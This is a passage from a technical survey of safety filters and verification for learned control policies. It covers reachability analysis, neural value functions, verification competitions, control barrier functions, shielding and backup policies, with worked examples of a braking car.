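| 5 | 4 or 6 | 6 | deleted in round 1 |
| 6 | – | – | failure |

The algorithm starts with cells 1 to 5. In round 1 it deletes cell 5, because both actions there can take the boat over the fall. Cell 4 stays in the set this round because cells 3 and 5 were both in the set when the round began. In round 2 the algorithm deletes cell 4, because both actions there can take the boat to cell 5, which is no longer in the set. In round 3, rowing from any of cells 1 to 3 keeps the boat within those cells, so the algorithm deletes nothing and stops with Ω* = {1, 2, 3}. Both actions are safe in cells 1 and 2, but only rowing is safe in cell 3.

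Suppose that rowing in cells 4 and 5 takes the boat upstream nine times out of ten. A crew that keeps rowing from cell 4 then escapes with a probability of 0.9/0.91, or about 99%. The algorithm still deletes cell 4 because it treats the current as an opponent who always picks the worst possible outcome. Tumova and colleagues describe this view as a game on a graph.

The same algorithm can enforce safety rules about sequences of events. For a deadline, such as "reach the target within thirty minutes", an engineer adds a clock to the state. For more complicated formulas, a program builds an automaton, which records the parts of the formula the system has already satisfied. Each state in the enlarged model pairs an original state with an automaton state. Tumova and colleagues warn that the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, although it is usually much smaller in practice.

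With infinitely many states, the deletions may never end. *GenSys* (2021) presents a tool for such models that guarantees a result only if the procedure terminates. In the car example, each round extends the check by half a second. If the car's top speed is 50 m/s, it can always stop within ten seconds, so nothing changes after twenty rounds. With no top speed, every round reveals new crashes at higher speeds, and the procedure never terminates.

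### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

For continuous states, engineers usually describe the safe set with a function instead of a list. The *safety value function* V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have, starting from s, if it always acts as well as possible. It is negative exactly where failure is unavoidable. For the car, V = d − v²/(2b), the distance to spare. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the equation that V satisfies, where f(s, a) is the next state:

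V(s) = min{g(s), max_a V(f(s, a))}

The smallest margin from now on, V, is the smaller of the present margin, g, and the value of V after the best available action. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, the present margin is 50, and the best action in the table (full braking) leaves 10 metres to spare, so V = 10. If one starts with V = g and applies this rule repeatedly, the set of states with V ≥ 0 shrinks just as it does in the deletion algorithm. *GUARDIAN* (2026) defines V as the limit of such steps in a game where disturbances such as wind push the system towards failure.

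*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is the continuous-time version. Let V(τ, x) be the smallest margin over the next τ seconds from state x. As Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) explain in *ConDR*, it solves

max{∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V), V − g} = 0, with V(0, x) = g(x)

H(x, ∇V) = max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w)

f is the rate at which the state changes, u is the controller's action and w is the disturbance. H is the rate at which V changes as the system moves, when the controller chooses u to maximise that rate and the disturbance minimises it. Neither term in the first line can exceed zero, and at least one must equal zero. Either the present margin is the smallest, so V = g, or V changes with τ at the rate H. With no disturbance, a car's remaining distance and its stopping distance both shrink by v metres per second under full braking. H is therefore zero, and V no longer changes once τ is long enough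 for the car to stop.

A shorter τ gives a weaker guarantee. The car at 30 metres and 20 m/s can avoid a collision for one second by braking, so V(1, x) is positive even though the crash is inevitable. The experiments in *ConDR* all use a horizon of one time unit, so their "safe" states are safe for that long but not necessarily forever.

### Why grids fail as dimensions are added

The traditional method stores V at the points of a grid. For a chase between two aircraft, Givens and colleagues needed only three numbers to describe the state (relative position and heading), and they used 81 grid points for each. The other rows of this table apply the same resolution to the car and to the larger systems in their paper, at four bytes per point:

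| Dimensions | System | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Braking car | 6,561 | 26 kilobytes |
| 3 | Two aircraft, relative positions | 531,441 | 2 megabytes |
| 6 | Two aircraft, absolute positions | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 terabytes |
| 9 | Three vehicles | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 600,000 terabytes |
| 13 | Four-rotor drone | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 26 trillion terabytes |

Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous dimensions, and *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts it slightly lower. A coarser grid doesn't help much, because even ten points per dimension would mean ten trillion points for the drone and would badly blur the boundary of the safe set. Engineers can sometimes split a problem into smaller ones or describe it with fewer numbers, as with the relative positions of the aircraft, but most systems don't allow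 this.

### Neural networks as value functions

A neural network can store an approximation of V in its weights instead of on a grid. DeepReach, the method *ConDR* builds on, trains such a network without examples of correct values of V. It draws random states and times, measures how far the network is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

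Other methods train the network on the step-by-step equation for V, as in reinforcement learning. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is difficult because the equation is not a *contraction*, meaning that applying it repeatedly need not bring different initial guesses closer together. For instance, if no margin is lower than −1,000, a function that gives every state that value satisfies the car's equation but classifies every state as unsafe. Researchers usually add a discount factor, which makes the solution unique but changes the problem slightly. Lee and colleagues instead get a contraction from how they divide time and space into small steps.

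Any trained network will be slightly wrong, and near the boundary of the safe set a tiny error can change whether a state is classified as safe. If the true value is −0.01 and the network returns 0.01, a filter will let the system enter a state from which failure is unavoidable. DeepReach penalises errors in both directions equally. When Givens and colleagues compared it with the exact solution, its values erred on the cautious side in 66% of states in the three-dimensional aircraft problem and only 47% in the six-dimensional version. *ConDR* trains the network to underestimate the value slightly, which raised these figures to 96% and 99%. In six dimensions, the share of unsafe states that the network classified as safe fell from 1.2% to 0.06%.

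The remaining errors still allowed collisions. In a six-dimensional test, simulated aircraft started in states that the exact solution had shown to be safe, and a trained pursuer chased them. They collided in 16% of runs without a filter, 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with *ConDR*. A low error rate across all states is therefore weak evidence that a filter will prevent collisions. One likely reason is that a good pursuer drives the aircraft to the boundary of the safe set, where errors matter most. The aircraft also takes its escape manoeuvre from the slope of the same imperfect function.

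### Checking the approximation separately

Both *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) and *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) conclude that training alone gives no guarantee, so someone has to check the network after training.

Sampling is the check that takes the least computation. Givens and colleagues prove that if the network violates the equation by at most δ everywhere, raising the safety threshold from zero to δ times the horizon restores safety. But they could measure the violation only at 200,000 random points. This gave them 99.9% confidence that their bound held for 99% of the sampled domain, but they do not call this a formal certificate. The bound could fail in the other 1%, which could include the states to which a pursuer drives the aircraft.

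Sampling exposes bad approximations. For their drone, Feng and colleagues looked for a region in which they could be almost certain that at most 1% of states led to failure. Their network classified 3.73% of all states as safe, and they could certify a region covering 3.65%. They could not certify any of the 68% that a competing reinforcement-learning method classified as safe.

A formal check has to cover every state. The method in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) searches for states where the neural network breaks the required conditions and retrains it on them. From time to time, an exact optimisation program tries to prove that no such states remain. The proof is hard because it has to track whole sets of states through the network's nonlinear parts. It also depends on a model of the system that the method learns from data.

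Another approach doesn't require the learned part to be correct. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) start with a small region B in which they can prove that a simple controller keeps the system safe. They then train a backup policy to reach B quickly. Their safe set consists of all states from which the backup policy reaches B within a fixed time without failing. A program can test whether a state is in the set by simulating the policy from that state. If the backup policy is poor, the set is smaller, but the states in it are still safe.

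Oh and colleagues compared the two ways of using a learned component. A filter that relied on the learned value function reduced safety violations during training but did not eliminate them. A filter that simulated the learned fallback policy to check that the vehicle would stop had no violations in five runs on each task.

### The size of system reached so far

The largest systems in this work have the weakest evidence of safety:

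| Work | Size of system | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 10 dimensions (drone) | Proof, if the model is exact |
| Givens and colleagues | 13 dimensions (drone) | Statistical bound from sampled states |
| Feng and colleagues | 13 dimensions (drone) | Region with at most 1% failures, at very high confidence |
| Lee and colleagues | 40 dimensions (network of linked variables) | Tests against other learned methods |
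| Feng and colleagues | 80 dimensions (network of linked variables) | Comparison with the exact solution |
| Feng and colleagues | Over 16,000 inputs (racing car) | Trial runs |

The results in the last two rows are weaker than they look. The 80-dimensional problem splits into simpler parts, which is why an exact solution exists for comparison. Even there, the network wrongly approved about 2% of the states from which success was impossible. Most of the racing car's 16,000 inputs are pixels in a picture of the track, and the car has only a few physical variables. In simulation, the filtered car had no collisions in 50 trials of 40 seconds each, while the unfiltered car crashed in about half of its trials. That is a large improvement, but 50 clean trials cannot rule out a collision rate of 5% per trial.

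## Ways to pair a learned policy with a component that enforces the specification

Engineers can use a safe set in two ways. They can try to prove in advance that the learned policy will never take the system outside the set, or they can check each action the policy proposes while the system runs. With a proof, the running system needs no extra component and nothing overrides the policy. But such proofs are hard to get for all but small networks, so many designs check actions at run time instead.

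### Proving the policy safe before use

A neural network is a long formula, and a computer can prove things about its outputs as it can for other formulas. Take a toy policy with a single input x that outputs the acceleration

a = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU(z), a common building block of neural networks, equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a policy outputs a = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where x can take any value from 0 to 2, and a must never exceed 1. Tests can't cover every x, so a verifier computes bounds that hold over the whole range. If it bounds the two terms separately, the first is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so a is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the rule. *Linear bound propagation* bounds each term with a straight line instead of a single number. On this range the first term equals x and the second is never below x − 1, so a is at most x − (x − 1)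 = 1, which proves the rule. If the lines are still too loose, the verifier splits the range and repeats the process on each part.

Developers of verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest round, which a program that combines linear bounds with splitting won. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a property of the outputs and a time limit. Four of the problem sets give an idea of the sizes involved:

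| Problem set | Parameters in the network | Inputs | What the verifier has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | Small changes to one picture don't change its label |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The same |
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is right for a whole range of situations |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Two safety conditions hold in every state |

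These are problems that the organisers set, whether or not any tool solved them. The 138 million parameters are also a poor guide to what a verifier could do for a driving policy, because the image problems cover only the immediate neighbourhood of one picture, and in some of them only a single pixel varies. A proof that a car never crashes has to cover every state the car can reach. The safety certificates in the last row come closest to that, but their networks are among the smallest in the competition. Even the local problems can take a long time. For another problem set, Kaulen tested image classifiers that researchers had trained specifically to make such proofs possible. With 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties, the winning verifier ran out of time on about 5% of them, and on 14% for one of the networks.

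In the aircraft problems, a typical property states that the network gives suitable advice whenever the other aircraft is in a certain range of positions. But a single piece of good advice doesn't prevent a collision. To prove that the aircraft never collide, a verifier would have to start with a set of states, compute every action the network might choose and every state those actions might lead to, and repeat this for the length of the encounter. The bounds on the possible states are slightly too wide at every step, and the excess tends to build up until the verifier can no longer rule out a crash.

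A *certificate function* gives each state a number so that a verifier doesn't have to follow the system through time. The verifier only has to show that the number is negative in every failure state and that the system can never get from a state with a non-negative number to one with a negative number. Researchers often train a neural network to be the certificate by penalising it wherever it breaks these conditions on sample trajectories. Manganaris and colleagues explain that the result may still be invalid, because the network may be too simple to represent any valid certificate or the training may have missed part of the state space. Certificates also suit only a narrow range of rules, mainly that the system stays within some region or settles into some state.

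Checking a trained certificate has become much faster. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, divide the state space into small regions and compute linear bounds for each. A region can pass, fail with a counterexample, or remain undecided, in which case the program splits it. On an inexpensive graphics card, this took 1.7 seconds for a certificate with two layers of 64 units, while a general-purpose logic solver needed more than ten minutes. A certificate with about 66,000 parameters took under two and a half minutes, while the solver timed out. Verification time depends on more than network size. For a different system, another certificate with two layers of 64 units took 36 minutes and more than three million regions.

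Users have to trust a verifier, which can itself contain bugs. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on that input, but a report that no counterexample exists is harder to check. The competition therefore awards 10 points for a right answer but deducts 150 for a wrong one, and it includes problems with known answers to catch faulty proofs. These safeguards matter more now that AI systems write verifiers. According to Ladner and colleagues, the second-place tool, vibecheck, took two months of work with an AI coding assistant.

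Another approach is to replace the policy with something easier to verify. In 2018 Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. The network labels states with the action it would take, and VIPER fits a tree to them, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. It then runs the tree to see which states it reaches, has the network label those too, and repeats the process. A tree sorts states with simple questions such as "is the speed above 15 m/s?" and gives one action for each combination of answers, so a verifier can check the combinations one by one. The researchers proved that one of their trees never lost a toy version of the video game Pong.

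The proof covers only the tree, so engineers have to run the tree in the car instead of the network. That works when a few meaningful numbers describe the state, but it works poorly with camera images, because testing the brightness of one pixel reveals little about the road. Even for the braking car, a tree that tests one quantity at a time can only approximate the boundary of the safe set, the curve d = v²/10, with a staircase.

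Robots increasingly use policies that neither approach can handle. Manganaris and colleagues note that many verification tools work only on fairly shallow networks built from simple parts such as ReLU. They add that the best robot policies are now often transformers (the type of network behind language models) or diffusion models (which produce actions by gradually removing noise). Researchers have begun working on verifying such networks, but the transformers in the competition had only two or three layers.

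### Five ways to handle one unsafe proposal

A run-time filter works the same way however large the policy is. Take again the car that can brake at 5 m/s², 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the next half second, which would leave the car 4.35 metres short of its stopping distance. Every design in this table prevents that, but they don't all do the same thing instead:

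| Design | What the car does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Coasts or brakes | The policy chooses between the safe actions |
| Replacement | Brakes at 5 m/s², for example | The designer chose this substitute |
| Projection (with a constant of 2) | Coasts | Zero is the nearest permitted acceleration |
| Predictive filter, looking 4.5 seconds ahead | Coasts | The car can still stop in time afterwards |
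| Switching | Brakes at 5 m/s² | A backup policy takes over |

In *masking*, the filter works out which actions are safe in the current state and sets the probability of all the others to zero before the policy chooses. Suppose the policy gives accelerating a probability of 0.6, coasting 0.3 and braking 0.1. If only accelerating is unsafe, the filter removes it and scales up the rest, so the car coasts with probability 0.75 and brakes with probability 0.25. If the car starts in the safe set and the model is right, the car never leaves the set. The policy still chooses between the safe actions, and it usually encodes more about the task than the filter does. However, the filter needs access to the policy's probabilities and a complete list of the safe actions. That list is simple to make for three actions but not for a throttle with a continuous range.

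In *replacement*, the policy picks an action, and the filter checks it and substitutes a safe action if it is unsafe. The filter requires no information about how the policy works, and it has to check only one action at a time. Alshiekh, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in 2018, with one version that acts before the policy's choice and one that acts after it. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes that work as turning a rule in linear temporal logic into a verified controller that acts as the shield, but says it can handle only finitely many states and actions. Replacement gives the same guarantee as masking whichever safe action the filter substitutes, so designers can choose a gentle substitute or a drastic one.

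### Projection with a control barrier function

When actions are continuous, a filter can look for the safe action closest to the one the policy wanted. It needs a *control barrier function*, a certificate h that is zero or more in a region the system should stay in and negative outside it. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, f describes what happens without any action, and g describes the effect of the action (it has nothing to do with the margin function g). Vertovec and colleagues give the condition that some available action u must satisfy in every state of the region:

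∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α increases with h and is zero at zero, and the simplest choice is a positive constant times h. Far from the boundary, h may therefore fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. At each moment, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, where u_π is the action that the policy proposed:

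minimise ‖u − u_π‖² subject to the inequality above and the limits of the motors and brakes

This is a *quadratic program*, because it minimises a squared distance under constraints that are linear in u. Computers solve small ones very quickly.

For the car, h = d − v²/10 is the distance to spare. The distance d shrinks at the rate v and the speed v changes at the rate u, so h changes at the rate −v − vu/5. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, h is 10 and its rate of change is −20 − 4u. With a constant of 2, the condition becomes −20 − 4u + 20 ≥ 0, which permits only u ≤ 0. The permitted action nearest to +2 is therefore zero, so the car coasts.

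With a constant of 1, the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more straight away. With a constant of 3, the filter allows accelerations up to 2.5 m/s², so it would let the proposal through. In theory the car would still be safe, because the condition tightens continuously as h falls and would soon force it to brake. But a car that chooses a new action only every half second would be 4.35 metres short by the time the filter checked again.

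A constant of 2 is not safe everywhere either. At 54 metres and 20 m/s it allows an acceleration of 2 m/s², and after half a second the car has 35 centimetres less than it needs to stop. This happens because the inequality applies to a single instant, while the car holds its action for much longer. Yun and colleagues therefore explicitly make their continuous-time guarantee conditional on the controller acting fast enough. A safety margin would also help.

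A good barrier h has to include what the car will need later, in this case its stopping distance. Distance alone, h = d, doesn't work because it shrinks at the rate v whatever the driver does with the pedals at that moment. The inequality becomes −v + α(d) ≥ 0, which doesn't contain u. At 20 m/s with a constant of 2, it holds at 50 metres even if the car accelerates as hard as it can, and it fails within 10 metres whatever the car does. Nobody can simply write down what a complicated robot will need later, so researchers train barriers and then have to verify them. If h is valid, the quadratic program always has a solution inside the region, and a system that starts in the region and obeys the inequality continuously stays there.

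The smallest change now doesn't always give the smoothest ride. With a constant of 2, the car coasts for half a second, which uses up all its spare distance. It then has to brake as hard as it can for four seconds and stops with its bumper against the obstacle. Braking gently from the start would have been more comfortable.

### Looking for a way out before each action

A *predictive safety filter* needs no barrier that covers the whole region. It looks for a safe route from the current state only:

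1. Search for a sequence of N actions that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposal, causes no failure on the way, and ends in a *terminal safe set*, where a simple controller can keep the system safe for ever.
2. If the search succeeds, store the sequence and carry out its first action.
3. If it fails, carry out the next action of the stored sequence.
4. Repeat at the next time step.

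For the car, the terminal safe set can be all states in which it is stopped and not touching the obstacle. No safe route begins with acceleration above zero, so the filter lets the car coast and stores a plan to brake fully for the following four seconds. If the next search fails or takes too long, the car can still follow this plan. The guarantee therefore holds even when the filter finds no new route, provided that a first one exists and the model predicts the car's motion correctly. In practice, engineers tighten the limits to leave room for model errors.

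The filter can be too cautious if it doesn't look far enough ahead. The car needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s under full braking, so a filter that looks only four seconds ahead would have to brake fully at once, even though coasting for another half second is safe. A filter that looks three seconds ahead would find no route at all. A larger terminal safe set helps, because the car could then finish its route while still moving. Looking further ahead also helps but takes more computing, and if the system's equations are complicated, the search may miss a safe route.

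### Handing control to a backup policy

Switching between controllers requires no search. The system has a fast or sophisticated controller that nobody has verified, a simple one that engineers trust, and a test that determines which one runs. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this design, called the *Simplex* architecture, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s so that operators could try new control software without relying on it.

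*Model predictive shielding* applies the idea to learned policies. Like the backup-policy filter of Mootz and colleagues, it checks the state that the proposed action would lead to, but it does so by simulating the backup policy from that state for a fixed number of steps. It allows the action only if the simulated system comes safely to rest or reaches another condition in which it can remain. The guarantee requires an accurate simulation and a starting state from which the backup policy works.

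The test is quick because it examines a single path, but a backup policy that can only stop can make poor progress. Suppose the learned policy in the car always proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The backup policy brakes at full force for a second and a half, until the car has slowed to 12.5 m/s. The test then allows half a second of acceleration before the car has to brake again. The car avoids the obstacle, but the ride is jerky.

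A backup policy can prevent a robot from completing its task if its interventions bring the robot no closer to the goal. Banerjee and colleagues simulated robots that had to reach the centre of a rotating circular wall with one small opening. The hardest version had two thick walls, one inside the other. Whenever a robot came too close to a wall, the backup policy pushed it back out. By the end of training, most robots in one version of this task never got past the first opening.

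### Planners that choose a useful recovery

A state often has several safe ways out, and some of them also help with the task. A robot heading for an obstacle can stop, but it may also be able to steer round it. Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding, the method of Banerjee and colleagues, uses the same simulation test as before but hands over to a planner when the test fails. The planner looks for the sequence of actions that maximises

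R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

R is the reward for each step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q is the learned policy's estimate of the total reward after the last planned step. The planner may use only states from which the backup policy would work. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again at the next step. If it finds no allowed sequence, the old backup policy takes over.

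The estimate Q lets a short plan account for what happens after it ends. In one of Banerjee's examples, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Both routes earn about the same reward within the planner's range, but beyond that range there is a puddle on the right, and driving through it reduces the reward. The policy has learned lower values for states near the puddle, so the robot goes left.

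This division of labour is sensible because the learned estimates determine only which safe route the robot takes, so if they are wrong, the robot takes a bad but safe route. Banerjee's team saw this early in training, when robots got through the gates but then wandered because the estimates didn't yet favour the goal.

The researchers tested the method on five tasks with fixed surroundings and eight with moving obstacles. Across the moving-obstacle tasks, the filter intervened 76% less often than with ordinary model predictive shielding. In one version of the double-wall task, the number of interventions per run fell from about 240 to 24, and the average score rose from −0.9 to 13. The simpler tasks often showed little or no difference. Part of the improvement came from training, since the policy learned from the planner's recoveries and needed fewer of them later.

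Banerjee and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the reward lost through imperfect recoveries. If the planner has unlimited time to search, the bound shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where n is the number of steps it looks ahead. This guarantee is weak for the short horizons they used. If γ is 0.99, a common value, looking five steps ahead instead of one lowers the bound by only 4%. The experiments are better evidence that five steps are enough, at least for these tasks.

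Their unoptimized program also took 0.4 seconds to plan each step, during which a car at 20 m/s travels eight metres. The method assumes a perfect model with no randomness, which is realistic for a rotating wall in a simulator but not for a road.

### Training the backup policy and projecting onto what it allows

Yun and colleagues keep the backup policy but avoid both the abrupt switch and the planner. As in their computation of the safe set, a learned backup policy steers the system into a small region where a simple controller is provably safe. At each moment, their method simulates the backup policy from the current state and calculates how a small change in the current action would affect every point on the simulated path. This gives many inequalities, like the one for a barrier function, that require the path to avoid failure and end in the small region. A quadratic program then finds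 the permitted action closest to the learned policy's proposal.

The backup policy's own action always satisfies these inequalities in theory, so the quadratic program has a solution wherever the backup policy works. The simulation also accounts for delayed effects, which made h = d useless for the car. In one of Yun's experiments, a simulated four-rotor drone had to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling it must not cross. Tilting the drone affects its height only after a delay, so a hand-written barrier used for comparison could adjust only the thrust. The simulated path also showed how tilting would help.

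In 10,000 simulated test flights, the drone never crossed the ceiling. This suggests that the program carries out the mathematics correctly, but it isn't independent evidence that the method is safe, because the simulator used the same equations that the proof assumes. The drone's root-mean-square deviation from its route was 0.59 metres, compared with 1.34 metres with a hand-designed backup policy, 1.99 metres with model predictive shielding and 3.71 metres with the hand-written barrier. The researchers didn't test Banerjee's planner.

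Most of the learned backup policy's gain over the hand-designed one seems to come from working in a larger region. Near the ceiling, it could recover from 69% of the relevant states, compared with 36% for the hand-designed policy. The complete filter took 0.62 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor, although it had to satisfy 110 inequalities. Adding two side walls raised the number of inequalities to 312 and the time to 0.82 milliseconds.

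When Yun's team removed the filter after training, none of the flights were safe. The policy had learned to rely on the filter, so nobody should treat a policy trained this way as safe on its own. In an easier task, keeping a vehicle in its lane, model predictive shielding broke the rule in about 2% of runs, even though it too comes with a proof. Yun and colleagues don't identify a cause, but they note that the controller they tested acts only at intervals, which is also why the barrier for the car fails at 54 metres.

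### Robots that act on images and instructions

A *vision-language-action model* is a large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Verifying such a model directly is far from feasible, but each movement it proposes can still go through a projection or a switch, as with any other policy. The difficulty is getting the measurements the filter needs. The condition for the car uses its distance and speed, and the condition for a robot arm might use the position of a person's hand. A model that turns pixels directly into movements doesn't have to produce these numbers, so another component has to measure them.

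NVIDIA's driving software, DRIVE AV, which debuts in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, has a design of this general kind. NVIDIA describes two sets of software that work side by side. One is an end-to-end AI model that turns sensor data into a driving plan and can include Alpamayo, the company's vision-language-action model. The other is what NVIDIA calls a "safety-certified perception and planning stack", with separate parts that recognise objects and plan a route. In the CLA, the system operates at what the industry calls Level 2++, meaning it can steer and brake in city traffic but a human driver must supervise it.

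NVIDIA's brief (2025) on Halos, its wider safety programme, includes a diagram of the two sets of software with the labels "Validated E2E Plan", "Fallback Plan" and "Safety Guardrails". This suggests a form of switching, in which the car follows the AI model's plan if it passes certain checks and a fallback plan otherwise. The company doesn't explain in either document what the checks are or how the car decides between the plans.

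Independent testing companies have assessed parts of the system. TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's development process and the operating system DriveOS 6.0 to the strictest level of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems. Neither assessment proves that the car will drive safely, because software can work exactly as its designers intended and still choose a dangerous manoeuvre.

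To offer a guarantee like those of the research systems, NVIDIA would have to publish the set of situations in which the fallback plan keeps the car safe, the assumptions this relies on about brakes and other road users, and an argument that the car always switches in time. Neither document contains any of these. Proving safety would also be much harder than for a backup policy that only brakes, because the second set of software has to recognise objects, predict their movements and plan a route. The Simplex architecture works best when the trusted controller is simple enough to verify, and NVIDIA reports seven million lines of safety-assessed code in its programme.

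## What enforcement costs when no risk is allowed and when some is

A filter changes what a system does only when it overrides the policy. Engineers train a policy to earn as much reward as possible, so they might expect every override to reduce that reward. Oh and colleagues cite several papers that raise this objection. Some argue that hard safety constraints disrupt learning and lower the best performance training can reach. Others describe policies that don't account for their filter and keep proposing the same unsafe action, so control switches rapidly between the two, which engineers call *chattering*. A slower example is the car whose backup policy brakes hard for a second and a half before every half second of acceleration.

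### How often a filter steps in

Overrides also have physical drawbacks. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) work with robots that make an emergency stop when a check fails. They point out that sudden braking is uncomfortable for people, that high torques strain the hardware, and that a robot can take a long time to recover from a full stop.

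Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured how often a zero-risk shield overruled agents in four simulated tasks. This shield blocks any action after which failure can no longer be ruled out. In the corridor, an agent crosses slippery cells near a pit. In power management, it has to serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out. In the two delivery tasks, a drone flies past obstacles and through a zone where it can hit other drones. The greedy agents learned to maximise reward alone, the timid ones learned from rewards that favoured safe choices, and the random ones picked any available action. The table gives the share of choices that the shield overruled in the first 50 steps:

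| Task | Greedy agent | Timid agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Power management | 23% | 2% | 20% |
| Small drone delivery | 79% | 45% | 28% |
| Large drone delivery | 84% | 1% | 24% |

Without a shield, the greedy and timid agents in the corridor would have fallen into the pit in one run out of eight. To remove that risk, the shield overruled 98% of their choices, letting through one in 50, or about one per run. The agent probably made one harmless move, then proposed crossing the slippery cells at each of the remaining 49 steps.

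An agent in this position is safe but may make no progress. In simulations by Banerjee and colleagues, for example, a backup policy kept pushing robots away from the opening they had to pass through. Safety rules do not forbid this kind of failure, which is called a loss of liveness.

The timid agents in the power and large delivery tasks rarely triggered the same kind of shield. How often a shield intervenes therefore depends as much on the policy as on the shield, which suggests training the policy to need fewer interventions. The obvious way is to subtract reward for each intervention. When Thumm and colleagues tried this in a simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 made no difference. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent learned to avoid triggering the shield above all else, and its task performance fell drastically.

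Thumm and colleagues propose a longer check instead. Each action in their system lasts several control steps. The basic shield checks only that the robot can still stop safely after the next step, while the longer check covers the whole action. If the robot might have to make an emergency stop partway through, the program replaces the action at the start, either with a random action that passes the check or with a movement towards a safe point nearby. They report few emergency stops and good performance with this method, although the program still overrides the policy, only earlier and more gently.

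### A perfect filter costs nothing in the long run

Heck's agents had all trained without the shield. Oh and colleagues prove that, in an ideal case, the objection does not hold if the same filter is used during training and afterwards.

Their *perfect safety filter* is a function φ that takes a state s and a proposed action a and returns the action that the system carries out. For every state in the maximal safe set Ω*, it has two properties:

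1. φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever a is.
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The filter therefore intervenes only when necessary. The car's barrier filter with a constant of 1 is not perfect in this sense, because it made the car brake at 50 metres, when coasting was still safe.

In the *filtered decision process*, the filter is part of the environment. The states are those in Ω*. If the policy proposes action a in state s, the next state and reward are those that follow from φ(s, a) in the original process. For example, if a car's policy proposes to accelerate and the filter makes the car coast instead, the policy learns that proposing to accelerate in that state has the results of coasting.

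The theorem has three parts:

- *Safe learning.* A system that starts in Ω* stays there throughout training, whichever learning algorithm the engineers use.
- *Convergence.* An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one, provided that its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold.
- *Optimality.* If a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered process, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any perfectly safe policy could earn in the original process.

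The first part follows from the definition of the filter. The second holds because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards. The third takes a short argument about the best achievable return V(s), the total discounted reward from state s onwards. In the filtered process it satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

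where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state after the system carries out φ(s, a). For the best perfectly safe policy in the original process, the equation is the same except that the maximum covers only the safe actions and there is no φ.

These two maxima are equal. Suppose that coasting is worth 5 to the car, braking is worth 3, and the filter turns accelerating into coasting. The filtered car chooses the largest of 3, 5 and 5, while a car that may choose only safe actions picks the larger of 3 and 5. In general, the filter can return every safe action, because it leaves safe proposals alone, and it returns nothing else. Because γ is below 1, each equation is a contraction and has exactly one solution, so the best returns are the same in every state of Ω*. Running the learned policy through the filter also produces the same actions as it did in the filtered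 process, so its return carries over too. (For infinitely many actions, the proof replaces the maximum with a least upper bound.)

The same argument explains why policies come to rely on filters. Accelerating and coasting both earn the car 5, so training doesn't teach it to stop proposing acceleration. A policy that is optimal in the filtered process can be disastrous without the filter, as Yun and colleagues saw when they removed theirs. The theorem also doesn't rule out chattering, because a jerky ride earns less only if the reward includes a penalty for jerkiness.

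### The tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh's team tested the recipe on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments. In the *Goal* task, a small robot car had to reach a target inside a walled square without touching the walls or any of four pillars. In the *Circle* task, it had to drive along the edge of a circle as fast as possible without crossing a wall. The car received 72 sensor readings in the first task and 40 in the second.

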